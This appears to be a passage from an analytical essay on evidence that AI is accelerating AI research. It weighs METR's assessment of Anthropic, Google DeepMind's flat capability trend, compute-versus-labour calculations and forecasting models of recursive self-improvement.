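
The most detailed evidence of a recent speed-up comes from one company, Anthropic. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

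The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says this gap may exist because the index understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

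Anthropic's unreleased models make it hard to argue that progress jumped just once, at the model called Mythos, with no change in pace before or after it. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could make that argument.

METR tentatively guesses that AI causes about 80% of the present acceleration. It thinks other factors also contributed in late 2025, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation (summarised in Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

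The choice of baseline may account for some of the speed-up, because the baseline period, March 2024 to October 2025, includes the arrival of reasoning models. For example, if a hypothetical company's index had risen by 10 points a year in the first half of that period and 20 in the second, the average would be 15, and continuing at 20 would count as a 1.33-fold acceleration. That wouldn't produce a doubling, but it would explain most of the 1.4-fold acceleration that METR gets with all developers included.

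By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an October safety report on its new model, found no significant speed-up. Google DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment. AI was writing most of the company's production code by then, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

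A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, credited Gemini's recent gains partly to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* adds that AI agents now control some of the computing resources used to develop new versions of Gemini. The October report and Kavukcuoglu's remark can both be true, because if improvements are getting harder to find, AI could contribute a lot to a company's progress and still only keep it on trend. But the report deserves more weight because it describes a measurement and his remark doesn't.

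### A different loop

METR attributes Anthropic's speed-up to AI systems doing the research, which is different from spillover between subproblems. In the idea production function, AI help raises research effort, L, while spillover raises what the same effort achieves.

In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson of Forethought splits the feedback loop into three stages. A better model supplies more research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort produces a better model. Experimental compute could limit the second stage. Spillover between subproblems would affect the third by making the same effort produce more improvement. Davidson concludes that the first stage is much stronger than he had thought, the second slightly stronger, and the third a bit stronger.

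The two kinds of help could reinforce each other. Suppose better memory lets an agent run experiments without supervision for a week instead of a day. A laboratory can put that agent to work on planning, so an advance in memory speeds up research on planning even if planning researchers learn nothing from it. With automation, the same agents could work on every subproblem, so an advance on one that improved the agents would speed up work on the others. If findings also carried over between subproblems, each hour of the agents' work would contribute more. Herd's conclusion could therefore come true mainly because agents are doing the research.

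How much extra labour would it take to double the pace? Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works it out roughly:

1. Capability depends on training compute as well as better methods. If each normally supplies half of the growth and compute keeps to its old pace, methods have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three.
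2. Discovering methods takes compute for experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to rise four- to ninefold.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed to sustain the new pace keeps growing. Cotra's guess for today is about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report that AI makes them about 12 times as productive. That is close to Cotra's figure, though people often misjudge how much a tool speeds them up.

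### What else could explain the acceleration?

Each candidate cause predicts something different.

| Main cause | What we should then see |
|---|---|
| More compute | Progress speeds up when compute starts to grow faster |
| More researchers | Progress speeds up when hiring does |
| Reasoning training | One change of slope, mostly on tasks a computer can check |
| AI help with research | Progress speeds up as internal models improve, most of all where staff use them heavily |
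| Changed tests | The acceleration disappears when old and new models take the same tests |
| Mutual reinforcement | Progress speeds up with the same inputs, gains in one ability follow gains in another, and weak abilities catch up |

If Cotra is right that Anthropic's human workforce has been growing at about its old rate, hiring explains little of the acceleration there. Changes to the tests may distort the time horizon, but they are a poor explanation for Epoch AI's results, since three measures built in different ways accelerated at about the same time. Training models to reason fits those results best, because the acceleration began with the first reasoning models and was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers during training.

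Epoch AI points out that reasoning models arrived when developers were also using much more reinforcement learning and models were using more compute to answer each question. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that progress will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute budgets and can't keep growing faster than the rest. METR's November estimate shows no slowdown yet.

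Compute is harder to dismiss. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but a company also uses compute to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers had become much more productive would have a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute for experiments. He uses a formula of Greenblatt's:

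software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Tripling software progress by adding only labour takes 7.4 times as much labour. If experiment compute also triples, tripling labour is enough. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50% after accounting for the extra compute.

The evidence for this is what Anthropic had reason to do, which is weaker than a record of what it did. Anthropic's compute spending grew from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You of Epoch AI in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Steady fourfold growth each year would explain fast progress, but not acceleration. Compute for experiments could explain the acceleration only if it had started growing faster than before. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside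 frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they divide their compute, which would help outsiders check whether this happened.

AI is also responsible for part of compute's contribution if a company buys more compute because AI has made its researchers more productive.

### Three predictions of mutual reinforcement

**If advances on one subproblem increasingly help the others, progress should speed up even with inputs held fixed.** Anthropic's inputs were far from fixed, so we can only ask whether they were enough to explain the speed-up. If AI made its researchers 12 times as productive, Cotra's square-root rule implies that they improve methods about 3.5 times as fast. Doubling the overall pace of progress requires them to improve methods about three times as fast. The extra labour would then account for the whole speed-up, leaving none to be explained by stronger help between subproblems.

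If AI only doubled researchers' productivity, the same rule gives a 1.4-fold increase, and something else must account for the rest. Davidson argues more generally that the less someone credits AI for the speed-up, the more they should believe that each unit of research effort now achieves more, unless other inputs such as hiring or experiment compute also sped up. Mutual reinforcement could explain part of the rest, as could an unusually effective new training method. METR's view of what the non-AI factors were in late 2025 is redacted.

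The steady trend in Google DeepMind's index is some evidence against mutual reinforcement. Its models need memory, planning and other capabilities just as Anthropic's do, so if progress on these capabilities had begun to compound, we'd expect to see it at both companies. Differences in how much each company's staff rely on AI could explain the contrast more easily. However, the two companies use different indices, and a modest acceleration could be hard to see in either.

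**If advances reinforce each other, gains in one subproblem should follow gains in another.** The published trends barely test this, because they combine many abilities into one number and none tracks memory, binding or planning separately. Several measures did change pace together when reasoning models arrived, which is what a common cause would produce.

Someone who favours Herd's view could fairly reply that learning to reason step by step and check one's work is progress on a subproblem, and that it raised performance on mathematics, programming and long tasks all at once. This supports Herd's prediction that self-checking would be valuable, but it is one improvement with many uses. Reinforcement would require better mathematics or programming to make the next advance in reasoning come sooner, most plausibly through AI systems that do the research.

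The prediction that **lagging abilities should catch up** has done worst so far. Long-term memory storage stayed at zero between GPT-4 and GPT-5 while other abilities rose steeply, and WeirdML scores kept to their old pace while three other measures accelerated. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's November tests, models were still weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. Kinniment and colleagues did find that models are improving at tasks that are hard to score, but to catch up, these weaker abilities would have to improve faster than the strong ones.

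We'd expect roughly this pattern if each ability improves mainly when developers find a way to train it. That is harder for a skill like choosing a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

### How forecasters model acceleration

One common way to include acceleration in a forecasting model is to assume that each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows about a thousandfold in 40 months. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, it becomes infinite at 40 months. The two curves are almost identical for the first few doublings, so recent data give little help in choosing between them. Some forecasters expect doubling times to shrink because a small gain in reliability can greatly lengthen the tasks an agent can finish.

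Other models include a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes AI systems increasingly accelerating AI progress. The group's later AI Futures Model simulates this. It tracks effective compute and estimates how much is needed for an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Automation then speeds up research, which increases effective compute.

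The model originally used METR's time horizons to set the level required for an Automated Coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the model's makers became dissatisfied with this because nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, and people disagree strongly about whether the trend should bend upwards. They now prefer to extrapolate the speed-up that AI gives to software engineers. They assume that the amount by which the speed-up exceeds 1 doubles at a steady rate. If engineers today work 1.5 times as fast, the excess is 0.5, and four doublings would raise it to 8, making them 9 times as fast.

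From METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up overall progress 1.7-fold, which is about what results from attributing 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9 to AI. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. *AI 2027* had predicted it five months later.

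In response, they kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate. The median date in these for a "Superhuman AI Researcher", an AI good enough for a company to prefer it to its entire human research staff, was February 2027. The date moved later when they also required the speed-up to have been 1.2-fold in May 2026, because progress tends to accelerate more slowly in simulations that fit both figures. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Davidson, looking at the same evidence, thinks progress still may or may not accelerate after full automation, because a shortage of compute for experiments might slow it.

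None of these forecasts includes coupling between subproblems such as memory and planning. They mainly use totals or broad skills, namely effective compute, the speed-up in coding, and "research taste", which is roughly skill at choosing what to try. In the AI Futures Model, better coding and better taste both speed up research overall, but this is the AI-research loop again rather than coupling between subproblems. The network model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues discussed earlier comes closest, but it links sectors of the economy.

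A forecast that leaves out coupling between subproblems isn't necessarily wrong, because a trend fitted to past progress already includes whatever help they gave one another. METR's 3.6-month doubling time also includes some AI help with research, since it comes partly from models that other AI systems helped to build. Speeding that trend up 1.7-fold for AI assistance would give a doubling every 2.1 months, or about 50-fold growth a year instead of 10-fold, but it would count some of the same help twice.
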